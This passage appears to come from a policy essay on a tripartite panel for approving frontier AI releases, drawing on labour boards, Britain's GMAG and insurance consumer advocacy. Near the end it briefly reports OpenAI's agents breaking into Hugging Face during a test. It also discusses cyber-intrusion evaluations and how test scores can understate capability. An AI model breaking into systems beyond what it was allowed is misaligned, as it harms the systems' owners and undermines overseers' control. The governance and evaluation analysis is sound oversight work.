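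The Scientific Panel has 60 independent experts and focuses on general-purpose models, including how to classify and evaluate them. Each EU country has at least one expert and no country has more than three, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. At least 80 percent must come from the EU and a few associated countries such as Norway, which leaves at most 12 places for people from elsewhere, including the United States, where most frontier developers are based. The panel can also issue "qualified alerts", formal warnings to the Commission's AI Office about systemic risks.

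Both bodies only advise and do not vote on individual models. A forum of 174 people would also be too large to review a model in a few weeks. It could still be a good source of members for a smaller panel, because it already brings together organisations that have studied the law.

### Where independent scientists belong

Scientists could take some of the public seats, form a fourth side, or advise the panel without voting. The main argument for having them only advise is that a biologist, for example, can estimate how much a model would help someone make a dangerous virus, but has no special authority to decide whether the model's benefits justify that risk to other people.

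If scientists filled the public seats, the panel, like Hassabis's proposed board, would have nobody to speak for the people affected. It may also need all the independent specialists it can find to examine the evidence.

The separation can't be complete. Scientists have to make value judgments when they decide which dangers to test for and how much evidence is enough for a warning. The sides might also ignore findings they dislike. A reasonable arrangement would have the scientists give the panel a written assessment before it votes, and require any member who rejects a major finding to explain why. The scientists should also be able to ask for a review that nobody else has requested, much as the EU's experts can issue an alert.

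### Britain's Health and Safety Commission

Britain's Health and Safety Commission is one of the longest-running examples of employers and unions making safety policy together. It existed from 1974 until 2008, when the government merged it with the Health and Safety Executive, the body that enforced its policies. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 gave it a chairman and six to nine other members. Ministers appointed three after consulting employers' organisations and three after consulting unions. They filled the remaining seats after consulting local authorities and other organisations, such as professional bodies.

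The Commission proposed regulations to ministers and approved practical guidance for employers, but it did not approve products. It worked by consensus, so members looked for proposals that employers and unions could both accept instead of outvoting one another.

The 1974 system covered many more people than earlier laws, which had left out some 5 to 8 million workers, according to Sirrs (2016), in *Risk, Responsibility and Robens*. The Act was mostly responsible for this expansion, but the Commission had to work out policies for the larger group. In the British Safety Council's *How Robens super charged the safety system*, a former inspector recalled that large companies increasingly invited inspectors to explain the new duties to managers. He also thought that employers, local authorities and unions had started to improve dangerous industries such as construction by working together on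 the Commission and its advisory committees.

His account is useful, but one official's memory isn't enough to establish how much the Commission achieved. Accident figures aren't enough either, because Britain lost many of its mines and heavy factories during the same decades that deaths at work fell.

The Commission did keep the support of people who disagreed about much else. In 1985, Margaret Thatcher's government told Parliament that the arrangements had "in general worked well", according to Hansard's *Health and Safety Commission*. Shortly before the merger, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, said it was "hugely supportive" of the Commission's work. The TUC was not impartial, because it had helped choose the Commission's members.

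Critics doubted from the start that employers and workers had enough in common for this approach. The historian Mike Esbester quotes Lady Summerskill, a Labour peer, who said that the report behind the 1974 Act "would bring rejoicing to the hearts of every irresponsible employer". A related criticism is that the search for consensus let employers delay a rule by refusing to agree to it.

Asbestos is the usual example. In 1976 the Commission decided to set up a committee on the health risks of this building material, which causes cancer and other lung diseases. The TUC and the Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' organisation, each nominated three members, who sat with four medical specialists and several others (Hansard, 1976). The minister announced the members in May. The committee had met twice by late October, and its next meeting was in mid-December (written answer,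 Hansard, 1976). It published its final report in 1979. Britain banned blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999.

That was slow for a material already known to be deadly, but the dates don't show that consensus was the cause. A committee of civil servants might have met just as rarely. Ministers also had to approve any ban, and an industry that still used asbestos could have lobbied them regardless of who sat on the Commission.

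Requiring consensus on an AI panel would favour the members who oppose release, because a developer could not release a model until the panel agreed. When the members of the Commission failed to agree on a new rule, by contrast, the old rules stayed in force and companies could carry on as before.

### The walkout of 1941

The National Defense Mediation Board, the War Labor Board's predecessor, showed what can happen when a majority overrules an important group. Roosevelt created it in 1941, before the United States entered the war, to prevent strikes from interrupting weapons production. His order gave it 11 members: four representatives of employees, four of employers and three "disinterested persons representing the public". The board could mediate and recommend a settlement but not impose one.

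The arrangement worked well for several months. Small panels with a member from each side handled nearly all the cases, and Chalmers and Derber counted only four in which a panel was not unanimous.

The board broke down in November 1941 over coal mines that belonged to steel companies. The miners' union wanted membership to be compulsory for everyone who worked there, and the board voted nine to two against this demand. The members from the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), one of the country's two main union federations, resigned in protest, and the CIO's unions withdrew all their cases. The board continued to handle disputes that didn't involve the CIO, so TIME's *National Affairs* exaggerated slightly when it reported that the board had no work left.

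The walkout also hurt the CIO. Its unions lost access to the mediators at a time when the danger of war made strikes unpopular, and its leaders were soon negotiating a return. Chalmers and Derber concluded that any side on such a board has a veto, because it can always leave, but that using the veto does that side considerable harm.

A later walkout had much less effect. In 1946, the two industry members of the War Labor Board's successor resigned, mainly because they wanted wage and price controls to end. President Harry Truman replaced them with people other industry representatives had suggested, and the board carried on.

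A similar walkout could cripple a voluntary AI standards body. But if the law required the panel's approval, a developer that withdrew its representative would still need permission to release anything. Public members would have less to gain from leaving, because they have no models to withhold.

### How the War Labor Board decided cases

After the attack on Pearl Harbor, employers and unions promised to avoid strikes and lockouts and to accept the decisions of a new National War Labor Board. The board had 12 members, with four from labour, four from employers and four neutral members. Unions had proposed only one neutral member and employers had proposed three.

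The neutral members were officially called "public members", but they did not represent consumers or any other affected group. According to TIME, William Davis, the previous board's chairman, led them, and the others were an economics professor, a university president and the dean of a law school. Their role was closer to a judge's than to that of a public member on an AI panel.

The neutral members had the deciding vote on almost every policy question and in most individual cases. Employers and unions usually wanted opposite things, so neither could win without neutral support. The neutral members also needed votes from one of the two sides, because a majority was seven of 12. If neither side would accept their solution, they chose the side with more reason to agree and threatened to vote for something that side would like even less.

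The method depended on several possible outcomes. A neutral member could, for example, offer employers a smaller wage increase in return for their votes. Members of an AI panel would have similar room to bargain if they could attach conditions to an approval, but much less if they could only approve or refuse.

The neutral members had less power when employers and workers wanted the same thing. Some companies that were short of workers asked to raise wages, although the board was supposed to hold wages down to prevent inflation. Union members and some employer members could then outvote the neutral members. They did so no more than three or four times on the national board, partly because its employer members generally supported strict wage controls. Such votes were also uncommon on the regional boards, whose neutral members could ask the national board to review a decision before its release.

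The same problem could be more serious for frontier AI. The public side and the developers might often oppose each other, which would leave the government with the deciding votes. Unlike the professors on the War Labor Board, the government may itself want to use the model.

The board also had to decide who could represent each side. Its labour seats went to the two main federations, the CIO and the American Federation of Labor. Independent unions repeatedly asked for seats, but the board refused because no single organisation represented them and it did not know where to draw the line. But it let many of them have an acceptable labour member on the temporary panels that heard their cases. An AI panel could similarly give small or open-source developers one of the industry seats when it reviewed a model like theirs.

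The number of seats doesn't have to match the number of votes. The board's Meat Packing Commission had five industry members, one from each major company, but normally only the member from the company involved acted on a case. This let each company contribute its knowledge without giving industry five votes. But it also let a company's own representative help decide its case, so an AI panel would need stricter recusal rules.

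Routine decisions did not need all three sides. From July 1944 to August 1945, staff decided nearly 96 percent of some 200,000 applications for voluntary wage or salary changes under policies the board had already set. Employers and unions accepted this because they could appeal to the board. An AI panel could likewise leave minor updates to models to its staff once it had decided enough similar cases.

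Deciding penalties jointly was harder. Employers and union officials who helped set fines had to act both as advocates and as judges, and the penalties were inconsistent. Chalmers and Derber argue in their book that the neutral members should have handled these cases alone, although most of the people involved probably disagreed. In Britain, the Commission made policy while officials at the Executive enforced it. An AI panel could similarly decide on releases and leave punishing developers to an agency or a court.

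The book concluded overall that the three-sided arrangement "worked well", mainly because employers and unions were more willing to obey decisions they had helped to make. Several of the authors had held senior positions on the board or its agencies, so they had some reason to be generous, but the book acknowledged that the war had made people more willing to compromise and that the board had been slow.

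They also considered letting employers and unions attend without voting. They expected non-voting members to argue just as much, feel less responsible for the result and resign more readily. This is a reasonable objection to non-voting industry seats, but it matters less when the law requires companies to obey the panel. The War Labor Board needed the cooperation of thousands of employers and millions of workers, while an AI panel would deal with only a few developers.

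### How the voting rule changes the odds

A hypothetical panel shows how much the voting rule can matter. Its nine members, three from each side, must decide whether to approve one model. The three industry members all vote for approval. The other six vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote for or against.

The coin-toss assumption simplifies real voting to represent a case where the evidence is evenly divided, so any difference in the results comes from the voting rule or the industry bloc. If all nine members voted as independent coin tosses and five votes were enough, the chance of approval would be 50 percent.

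Six coins can fall in 64 equally likely ways. The number of approvals among the six members is distributed as follows:

| Votes for approval among the six | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ways | 1 | 6 | 15 | 20 | 15 | 6 | 1 |

If approval needs five of the nine votes and industry's three members all vote yes, only two of the other six have to agree. At least two agree in 57 of the 64 possible combinations of their votes, so if each combination is equally likely, the chance of approval is 89 percent. If approval needs six votes, three of the six must agree, and the chance falls to 42 in 64, or 66 percent.

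Suppose instead that industry has no vote and approval needs four of the other six votes. The chance of approval is then 22/64, or 34 percent. It is below half because a three–three tie, which occurs in 20 of the 64 cases, counts as a refusal. If a neutral chair broke ties and was equally likely to decide either way, the chance would return to 50 percent.

The panel could also require a majority of the government members and a majority of the public members. Each side has a 50 percent chance of producing a majority, so the chance that both do is 25 percent. This rule protects the public side best, but it also lets any two public members or any two government members block a model. Under full consensus, all six would have to agree with industry, and the chance of that is 1/64, or about 2 percent.

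A higher threshold could help large developers keep out a rival, even though it is meant to restrain them. If the three industry members voted together against a small competitor's model, at least five of the other six members would have to support the model under the five-vote rule, which has a chance of 7/64, or 11 percent. Under the six-vote rule, all six would have to support it, and the chance would drop to about 2 percent.

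### When members do not vote independently

Members' votes will usually be correlated, meaning that one member's vote helps to predict another's. Government members may follow the same instructions, and all the members will see many of the same test results. The table shows the chance of approval under different patterns of correlation, still assuming that industry members vote in favour. The public members vote independently in every column except the last.

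| Votes needed for approval | All six vote independently | Government members vote as one, either way | Government members always join industry | All six vote as one, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five of nine | 89% | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Six of nine | 66% | 56% | 100% | 50% |
| Four of six, with no industry vote | 34% | 44% | 88% | 50% |
| Majorities of both government and public | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |

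If all six members always agree, the choice between these rules makes no difference. They could agree because the evidence is very clear, or because they all rely on the same faulty test, in which case six votes would be no more reliable than one. A panel needs more than one source of evidence for its members to correct each other's mistakes.

The risk is greatest when the government always sides with industry, perhaps because it wants the model for its own use. Together they have six votes, so the public members can't stop a release under either nine-member rule. Taking away industry's vote helps little, because the government then needs only one public member to agree. Of the rules in the table, only the one requiring a majority of each non-industry side still lets two public members block a release.

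That protection is probably worthwhile for a high-risk model, provided the panel can approve the model with conditions instead of only accepting or refusing it. Industry members could vote on the conditions and publish their dissents, which would give them some responsibility for the outcome without letting them outvote the public side.

The law must also say what happens if a side leaves. If all three public members walked out and approval still needed five votes, industry would need two of the three government members, and the chance of approval would fall from 89 to 50 percent. If approval needed only a majority of those present, industry would need just one government member, and the chance would barely change, at 88 percent. If the rule required a majority of the public members, nothing could pass until their seats were filled. Each side should therefore have alternates ready, and an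 outside body should be able to appoint new public members if the alternates leave too.

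## Choosing and supporting the public members

If two of three public members can block a release, developers and the government will care a great deal about who gets those seats. There are four main ways to fill them. Campaign groups or unions can nominate members, the government can appoint them, anyone can apply, or they can be chosen by lottery.

### Four ways to fill the seats

A member nominated by a consumer group or union answers to that organisation, which can replace her if she ignores its views. She will probably know a lot about the harm her group campaigns against and less about machine learning. The list of organisations that may nominate is the easiest part of the process to manipulate. A developer could fund a friendly group, and a government could leave a hostile one off the list. Unions and other groups with many paying members are harder to fake than groups with few or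 none.

Public members appointed by the government answer in practice to whoever can reappoint or dismiss them. Ministers can look for expertise and fill a vacancy quickly, but they can also choose people who agree with them. On a panel of nine, the government would choose six members, its own three and the three public members.

Open application probably produces the most expert members, because the selectors can insist on expertise. But a successful applicant has no constituency to answer to, and whoever writes the criteria can influence who is chosen. For example, if applicants needed five years' work on frontier models, most of those eligible would be former employees of the developers.

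Choosing the public members by lottery works like jury selection. Nobody can lobby the members in advance because nobody knows who they will be, and they answer only to their own consciences. Most would know little about AI, so the people who write their briefings could influence them heavily. Three members are also too few to represent a country. If a group makes up 20 percent of the population, a random draw of three has a 51 percent chance (0.8³) of including nobody from it. With 24 people, the chance falls to about 0.5 percent. A lottery therefore suits a larger jury that advises on a general question, such as how much risk of misuse is acceptable in return for better medical research.

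The methods can also be combined. Suppose consumer groups, unions and other organisations nominate 12 people who pass the independence tests below, and a lottery picks three of them. If a developer has got three people friendly to it into the pool, the chance that at least two of them get seats is 28 in 220, or 13 percent. A government that the developer had won over could appoint all three. The lottery doesn't help if the developer has influenced most of the pool, so the law should limit how many people each organisation can nominate.

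### Schwarcz's study of consumer representation

*Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs* (2014), by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz, compares two ways to strengthen consumer representation in regulation. In *proxy advocacy*, an independent government office argues for consumers before the regulator. Many American states used such offices in the 1970s and 1980s to contest utility rates. The second approach helps private consumer groups take part, by seating them on an advisory panel or paying their costs. Schwarcz calls this approach "tripartite", although it need not include a panel that makes decisions.

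Both designs respond to the same problem. A policyholder has little reason to spend weeks fighting an increase that costs her, say, $50 a year, while the insurer may have millions at stake. Schwarcz also described "information capture", in which an industry gains control over decisions by producing excessive information. A developer could do this to an AI panel by sending it thousands of pages of test results.

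His evidence came from state insurance regulation. According to *The Possibility of Preventing Capture* (2013), an introduction to that part of the book, he found considerable potential in several of the programmes and concluded that the two most successful forms might work especially well together. Drawing on his chapter, the book's editors, Moss and Carpenter, wrote in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that to succeed, consumer representatives need unity of purpose and focus, and their organisations need both legitimacy and expertise.

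The first condition is hard to meet for AI. One public member might care most about jobs, another about discrimination and another about biological weapons, and the developer could play them off against each other. Members can have different causes as long as they agree on what they are reviewing, which is easier if the law limits the panel to a few named dangers.

These findings come from case studies, which can suggest what helps but can't show how much. Schwarcz had also been a consumer representative. Wallach reviewed the book sceptically in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, objecting that its reform proposals mostly ignored its own warnings about how hard capture is to prove. But he added that such reforms could be justified on other grounds, including better democratic deliberation. A government can therefore support public members without first proving that its regulator is captured.

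### A public office in Texas

Texas has an independent Office of Public Insurance Counsel, which reviews insurers' proposed rates and policy terms. It can comment, object, and intervene as a party in rate hearings. By law, it must argue for whatever its head considers "most advantageous to a substantial number of insurance consumers". This gives the office a clear purpose without requiring every consumer group to agree.

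A fee of 5.7 cents on certain insurance policies pays for this work. In its *Agency Strategic Plan* (2024), the Office of Public Insurance Counsel estimated that its rate reviews had saved consumers almost $23 for every $1 it received over the previous two years, which implies savings of roughly $37 million. But the office made the estimate itself, and lower rates don't always help consumers, since they may lead insurers to stop selling policies. An AI panel's benefits would be even harder to measure, because nobody can reliably price an accident that didn't happen.

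The fee doesn't fully protect the office's budget. For 2024, legislators gave the office only about 39 percent of the money collected, or $1.3 million. Under the Texas Legislature's *Insurance Code*, the office will close in September 2029 unless the legislature renews it. In 2008, the staff of a state review commission proposed abolishing the office and moving its work into the insurance regulator, although Insurance Journal (2008) reported that the commission did not support the idea.

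A national office may need more than independence from politicians. In *Perilous Proxies*, Stein (2012) compared state consumer offices with the three most prominent federal ones, which Congress created in the 1970s and did not last long. He concluded that independence from political influence made state offices more effective but federal offices less effective. Federal offices did better when they had to answer to the consumers they represented. Three offices are a small sample, but the result suggests that an American AI panel's public office should have a board chosen by public groups.

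### Paying private groups in California

California's Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, lets any person intervene in a dispute over insurance rates. Insurers must pay the reasonable fees and expenses of challengers who make a "substantial contribution" to the outcome, according to the Daily Journal's *How California's insurance chief is quieting consumers to boost industry profits*. The article, which sides with the challengers, credits one of them, Consumer Watchdog, with blocking more than $6 billion in unjustified rate increases since 2003.

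In principle many groups can take part, but a brief from ICLE, a critic of the system, quotes Schwarcz as writing in 2012 that a diverse range of organisations had intervened until about 2004, and then a single one took over. Paying groups after the event may have contributed, since only a fairly large organisation can pay lawyers and experts for months without knowing whether it will get the money back.

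Consumer Watchdog also depends on rate challenges, which brought in more than 42 percent of its funding over two years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Does watchdog group actually represent Californians when challenging insurance prices?* Dave Jones, a former state insurance commissioner who had sometimes disagreed with the group, had no doubt that it was trying to help consumers. But the R Street Institute, in a 2015 report quoted in *Consumer Watchdog collects millions, but does it lower your insurance rates?*, argued that intervenors drag out cases because they can bill for more hours. An AI panel can avoid that incentive by paying its public members a salary.

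In autumn 2025, California's insurance department proposed new rules, partly to prevent "any single group from monopolizing the intervenor process" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Consumer groups blast plan to limit review of future California rate requests*). Consumer Watchdog (2025) objected that the proposal would limit how many of a consumer group's staff could be paid, while insurers could hire as many lawyers and experts as they liked. The department had identified a real problem, but limiting each group's paid staff is a poor way to attract new groups, and advance grants would help them more.

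### Lay members among specialists

Public members achieve less without support. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators work together, has long funded consumer representatives to attend its meetings. The programme covered their expenses, but consumer groups had to supply the advocates' time (Consumer Federation of America, 2003). In 2009 its budget was $120,000, and Birny Birnbaum, one of the representatives, estimated that more than a thousand industry representatives took part. Schwarcz, also a consumer representative at the time, said that most of them had other jobs and could do little between meetings (both cited in PropertyCasualty360, 2009). Birnbaum left in 2024 after 25 years because he no longer felt the work was doing much good (ThinkAdvisor, *Birny Birnbaum Gives Up NAIC Consumer Rep Role*, 2024).

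Research ethics committees face a similar difficulty. American rules require each committee that reviews studies on people to include at least one non-scientist and at least one person with no other tie to the institution. The same person can fill both roles, so a committee may have just one outsider. A lone outsider may hesitate to challenge the specialists, and she may not know whether she represents patients, the neighbourhood or only herself.

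An AI panel should therefore have several public members and tell them whom they represent. Britain's genetic manipulation group also had more than one public member.

### What a public member needs

The first requirement is to pay public members for their time. If five developers each submit three models a year and each review takes a member 60 hours, that member would work 900 hours a year, or about half of a full-time job. A volunteer could not keep up, and relying on volunteers would mostly attract retirees and people whose employers had a reason to lend them.

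Public members also need their own technical staff. Three or four experienced evaluators could check the developer's evidence, ask for missing tests and explain the results in plain language. They should report to the public members, since staff borrowed from the agency might hesitate to criticise its work. Whenever the public members were inclined to approve a release, one evaluator could argue against it, like the "devil's advocates" that James Kwak, another contributor to the book, recommended for agencies.

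These staff could work in an independent public office like the one in Texas. The office would argue the public's case and put evidence on the record, while the public members would vote. The office could also give grants to outside groups, which would combine Schwarcz's two designs. The members should be free to disagree with the office, or its head would effectively control all their votes.

Security clearance is harder to arrange because the executive branch decides who gets it. A government that disliked a public member could delay her clearance and keep her out of the most important cases. Alternates should therefore be cleared in advance, and the panel should not be able to approve a model on evidence that none of its public members is allowed to see. Clearance rules could still exclude some suitable people, such as foreign nationals, who might instead advise on the unclassified part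 of a review.

Members of all three sides should get the same file at the same time, including both the raw test results and the developer's summary. If industry members receive it two weeks earlier, they can settle on a position before the public members have finished reading. Equal access carries a risk for developers, because each additional reader could leak a trade secret. Penalties for leaking are a better way to address that risk than giving the public members a less complete file.

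Finally, public members need the right to publish a dissent under their own names. A dissent can't stop an approval, but it lets the groups that nominated these members see how they voted and why. Someone must first remove details that would help an attacker, and that person should not work for the developer or the agency that wants to approve the model. A fixed deadline, perhaps ten days, would keep this review from delaying publication until people had lost interest.

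### Testing for independence

Public members can have ties to a developer without receiving a salary from it. The tests below would cover the most important of these ties. The numbers are suggestions, and stricter limits would leave fewer qualified candidates.

| Tie to a developer | Suggested test |
|---|---|
| Shares | No shares or options in any frontier developer or its parent company, though broad index funds are acceptable |
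| Grants | No developer money in the member's own pay, and less than 5 percent of her employer's income from all developers over the past three years |
| Recent employment | No paid work for any developer in the past two years |
| Future employment | No paid work for any developer for two years after leaving the panel |

The share and grant tests should apply throughout a member's term, and the share test should also cover the member's partner. Members should also declare free computing power and early access to models, which may be worth more to a researcher than a small grant. Waiting periods after service discourage good candidates, so the panel could pay members part of their salary while they wait.

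Suppose a safety researcher works at an institute with an income of $10 million a year, and a developer provides $800,000 of it. That is 8 percent, so she fails the grant test even if none of the money pays her salary. Withdrawing from that developer's cases would not solve the problem, because she could still help the developer by voting against its competitors.

She also depends on developers for more than money. According to Wallach's review, Luigi Zingales argued in the same book that businesses influence academic economists partly because the economists need their data. Safety researchers similarly need access to developers' models. But if the panel excluded everyone in that position, it would lose many of the people who best understand the risks. A sensible compromise is to let her contribute to the scientific assessment, with her institute's funding disclosed, but not give her a public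 seat. She could become eligible for one if developers paid into a common research fund and had no say in who received grants.

Suppose a former laboratory employee left three years ago and still owns $2 million of the company's shares. She passes the employment test but fails the share test. If refusing the company's new model lowered the share price by 1 percent, her vote could cost her $20,000. She could gain the same amount if refusing a rival's model raised the price by 1 percent, so withdrawing only from her former employer's cases would again not be enough.

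She should sell the shares or give them up before joining. A blind trust would not help at first, because she would know what was in it until the trustee sold the shares. Private companies often restrict share sales, so she might have to wait or donate them to charity. She should also show that she is free to criticise the company. OpenAI once required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. It dropped the practice in 2024 after Vox reported it.

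A former laboratory employee who sells her shares may still have friends at the company and share its habits of thought. Kwak argued that regulators tend to favour people they identify with or know personally, even when no money is involved. She may also be unusually hostile to the company, especially if she resigned in protest. The panel should not reject her for being sympathetic or hostile, since every informed candidate will have some view of the companies. But it should avoid filling all three public seats with people from the same laboratory.

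## Running a review: evidence, secrecy and deadlines

The closest precedent for reviewing frontier models one at a time is Britain's Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which reviewed genetic engineering experiments from 1976 to 1984. In the early 1970s scientists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that a modified microbe could escape and cause disease. Nobody knew how large the danger was. GMAG advised laboratories on how securely they had to contain each experiment.

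### GMAG's members and procedure

GMAG had 19 members, according to *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology* (Russell, 1984). Eight were scientific and medical experts, four represented employees, four represented the public interest, two represented management, and one was the chairman, Sir Gordon Wolstenholme. Government departments sent observers but had no seats, so the group was not quite tripartite. The first members named in Parliament included a production director of the drug company Beechams and the head of the state microbiology laboratory at Porton Down (Hansard, 1976).

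The education department chose the public-interest members without publishing criteria. After two years it asked one of them, the philosopher of science Jerome Ravetz, to stand down for "balance and continuity". He had been active and sometimes critical, and he wanted to stay. Two of the other three wanted to leave, so Russell reasonably doubted that removing him helped continuity.

Each laboratory was supposed to have a biological safety officer and a safety committee. The laboratory sent GMAG a description of the proposed experiment, and GMAG assigned it to one of four containment categories, taking into account the experiment, the facilities and the training of the staff. Inspectors from the Health and Safety Executive had to visit before work in the two strictest categories could start. The laboratory's safety committee monitored the work afterwards.

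By mid-February 1978, GMAG had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, about seven a month, and 31 of them fell into the two strictest categories. Submitting proposals was voluntary until August 1978, when it became a legal duty for both companies and universities. No regulation required a laboratory to follow GMAG's advice, but the Executive could prosecute, and a court would probably have asked why the laboratory had ignored the advice.

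A researcher with approval for a low-risk experiment could make it riskier without telling anybody, a gap in the procedure that would also matter for AI. The Executive relied on surprise visits and on scientists' habit of publishing their results, but had no regular programme of follow-up visits.

GMAG's members agreed early on not to consider an experiment's scientific merit or social consequences, according to *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020). This kept the work manageable, but it left the public-interest members to argue mostly about laboratory safety, which the scientists knew more about.

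### From case law to a graded scale

At first, GMAG built up a kind of case law, in which earlier decisions guided later ones. In November 1978 it published a different approach, initiated by the biologist Sydney Brenner. Reviewers would estimate the risk of each experiment, using numbers where theory or data allowed, and then choose containment to match.

Russell thought the consultation on this scheme went well and produced valuable responses, but Huzair reports that British industry rejected the scheme because it wanted the same rules as American laboratories, and that other European countries responded coolly. By March 1979 the scheme's criteria were very close to the American ones.

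A graded scale makes decisions more consistent, but reviewers need experience before they can assign sensible scores. Russell noted that much of the data became available only after laboratories had used the technique for several years. An AI panel would probably have to start with case law too, but its old cases would be a poorer guide than GMAG's because each new generation of models can do things the last one could not.

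The government abolished GMAG in 1984. By then experts considered the physical hazards real but smaller than they had feared, according to Hansard's *genetic manipulation advisory group*. The committee that replaced GMAG had members representing employers and employees but none representing the public interest.

### The dispute over commercial secrets

Companies feared that sending their plans to GMAG would count as disclosure, and an inventor who discloses an invention too early can lose the right to patent it. They also feared leaks, since six members represented management or employees and might have connections with rival firms. All the members had signed the Official Secrets Act, but it concerned government property and seemed to offer companies little protection. Some firms with operations abroad might have moved their research there.

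GMAG asked a subcommittee to find a solution. It had a chairman and 13 members, ten of whom worked for drug and chemical companies, according to Hansard's *genetic engineering and manipulation*. The industry therefore had a large say in the rules that would protect its secrets, although the subcommittee dealt only with procedure and did not review experiments.

GMAG adopted the new procedure in December 1977 for a six-month trial. A company could ask the chairman to treat a proposal as sensitive. If he agreed, members with a conflicting interest withdrew and received no papers. Everyone else had to sign a confidentiality declaration before seeing the proposal and could discuss it only with the company's permission. GMAG also obtained an assurance that sending it a proposal would not in itself endanger a patent.

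The four union nominees objected that secrecy could conflict with their duty to the workers they represented. They abstained from the vote and at first did not sign the declaration (Hansard, 1978), so they could not see the sensitive proposals. By the meeting of 16 February 1978, three of the four had signed and joined the confidential discussions, according to Hansard's *genetic manipulation*.

After a year, GMAG called the scheme "not ideal" but workable. A parliamentary committee was unhappy that the group apparently had "first and second class members". Russell defended the compromise because few other countries covered industrial research at all. He added that union members were unlikely to assess the technical details themselves but could at least guarantee that somebody had. That guarantee is weak if the member has not seen the papers, and stronger if they have read them and have disagreed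 with the company before.

From July 1978, a section of the Health and Safety at Work Act, rather than the Official Secrets Act, covered GMAG's members. Huzair notes that this section allowed disclosure if health was at risk.

Drug companies continued to complain and wanted the Executive to take over GMAG's technical work, but they acknowledged that GMAG answered their proposals quickly. Scientists complained about the group's secrecy. The geneticist Robert Pritchard said in 1979 that GMAG reached its decisions "with all the openness of a papal enclave". Secrecy had protected the companies but left other researchers unable to learn from the group's reasoning.

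### A 30-day timetable

In a hypothetical example of a similar review for AI, a developer wants to sell a model that can carry out computer tasks on its own for many hours. The panel has nine members, three from each side. It can approve the release, refuse it or attach conditions, and it needs a majority of both the government members and the public members. It has 30 days, the same as the maximum in Executive Order 14409.

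| Days | Step | What the panel needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Check the file | The exact version of the model, raw test results, the company's latest audit and its incident record |
| 4–14 | Independent tests | Access to the model with and without its safeguards, computing power, and experienced evaluators |
| 12–17 | Questions to the developer | Engineers who can answer within two days, and private interviews with staff |
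| 18–20 | Closed and open sessions | A secure room, and a public summary of the evidence |
| 21–26 | Draft decision | Staff who can tell whether inspectors could check each condition |
| 27 | Vote | All nine members or their alternates |
| 30 | Publication | An independent editor who can remove dangerous details |

If the developer supplies the model six days late, the evaluators lose more than half their testing time. The 30 days should therefore start only when the file is complete and the evaluators can use the model.

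### Checking the file

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses what evidence outside reviewers could examine. The most useful evidence tends to be the most confidential. Organisation charts and board minutes show how a company intends to manage safety. Internal reports and approval emails show whether it has put procedures in place, and interviews show whether staff follow them. With system logs and access to the model, reviewers can check the company's technical claims for themselves.

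Their paper is about whether a company follows its safety framework, the document explaining how it will manage catastrophic risks. They suggest that an ambitious company have this reviewed every 12 months. A panel could not repeat such a review for each model in 30 days, but it could require the latest review in the file and concentrate on what had changed since then.

A company can follow its safety framework perfectly and still be unsafe if the framework is weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the group would have scored 54 percent.

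These scores measure written promises, so they may not reflect what the companies do. They are also partly subjective, and the criteria come from a model of risk management that one of the researchers helped develop. Whatever the exact scores, the study found that many frameworks say a company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, and a company can hardly break a promise like that. The panel therefore needs its own published standard, and the file should explain how the model meets it.

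The file may also describe an earlier version of the model if the developer continued training after its safety tests. To detect this, the panel can ask for a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Staff would compute the code when testing starts and again just before release. If the codes differ, the developer has to explain what it changed.

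The developer's incident record is harder to check. It should cover internal testing as well as products, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. A company may leave out events it considers minor, and most governments could not supply an independent list to compare it with. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

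Panel staff could compare the record with a random sample of the company's internal reports. Suppose the company has 200 reports and wrongly left five of them out of the record. If staff read 40, they have a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the five, and if they read 100, about a 97 percent chance. If they find even one serious omission, they should read the rest.

### Running independent tests

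No single type of firm has all the skills for this work. Homewood and colleagues rated evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research highly for their knowledge of frontier AI, but these firms were small and had never carried out compliance reviews. (METR employed one of the paper's authors.) The large accounting firms had the staff and compliance experience but knew less about frontier AI. The researchers suggested combining the two, which would also suit a panel, with evaluators testing the model and auditors checking the company's records. The panel should avoid firms that also sell services to the developer.

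Computing power can limit the tests as much as staff can. Suppose the evaluators want to run 200 tasks ten times each, and each run takes 12 hours. If they can do 100 runs at once, the 2,000 runs take ten days, which just fits the timetable. If the developer's system allows only 50 at once, they take 20 days. The evaluators would then have to drop half the runs, and the panel might not notice unless the evaluators report how many they had planned.

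Access to the model also creates risks for the developer, because a dishonest or careless evaluator could leak the model's weaknesses or even its weights. Homewood and colleagues cited a count of 247 security incidents that outside parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. The count was not limited to reviewers, so it is weak evidence about them. Still, the panel should record which files each person opens, give people only the access they need, and keep the most sensitive material in a secure room.

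### What the test results can support

In the invented case, the developer reports that its model broke into 2 of 40 practice networks, or 5 percent. The panel's evaluators give the same model better software tools, and it breaks into 11, or 28 percent. Neither team has made a mistake. A low score may mean the testers did not find the best way to use the model, so the panel should treat even the higher figure as a minimum.

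An attacker can also try more than once. If a model has a 5 percent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, ten independent attempts give it about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The real figure may be lower, because there may be some networks the model can never break into. Developers should therefore report results for repeated attempts as well as single ones.

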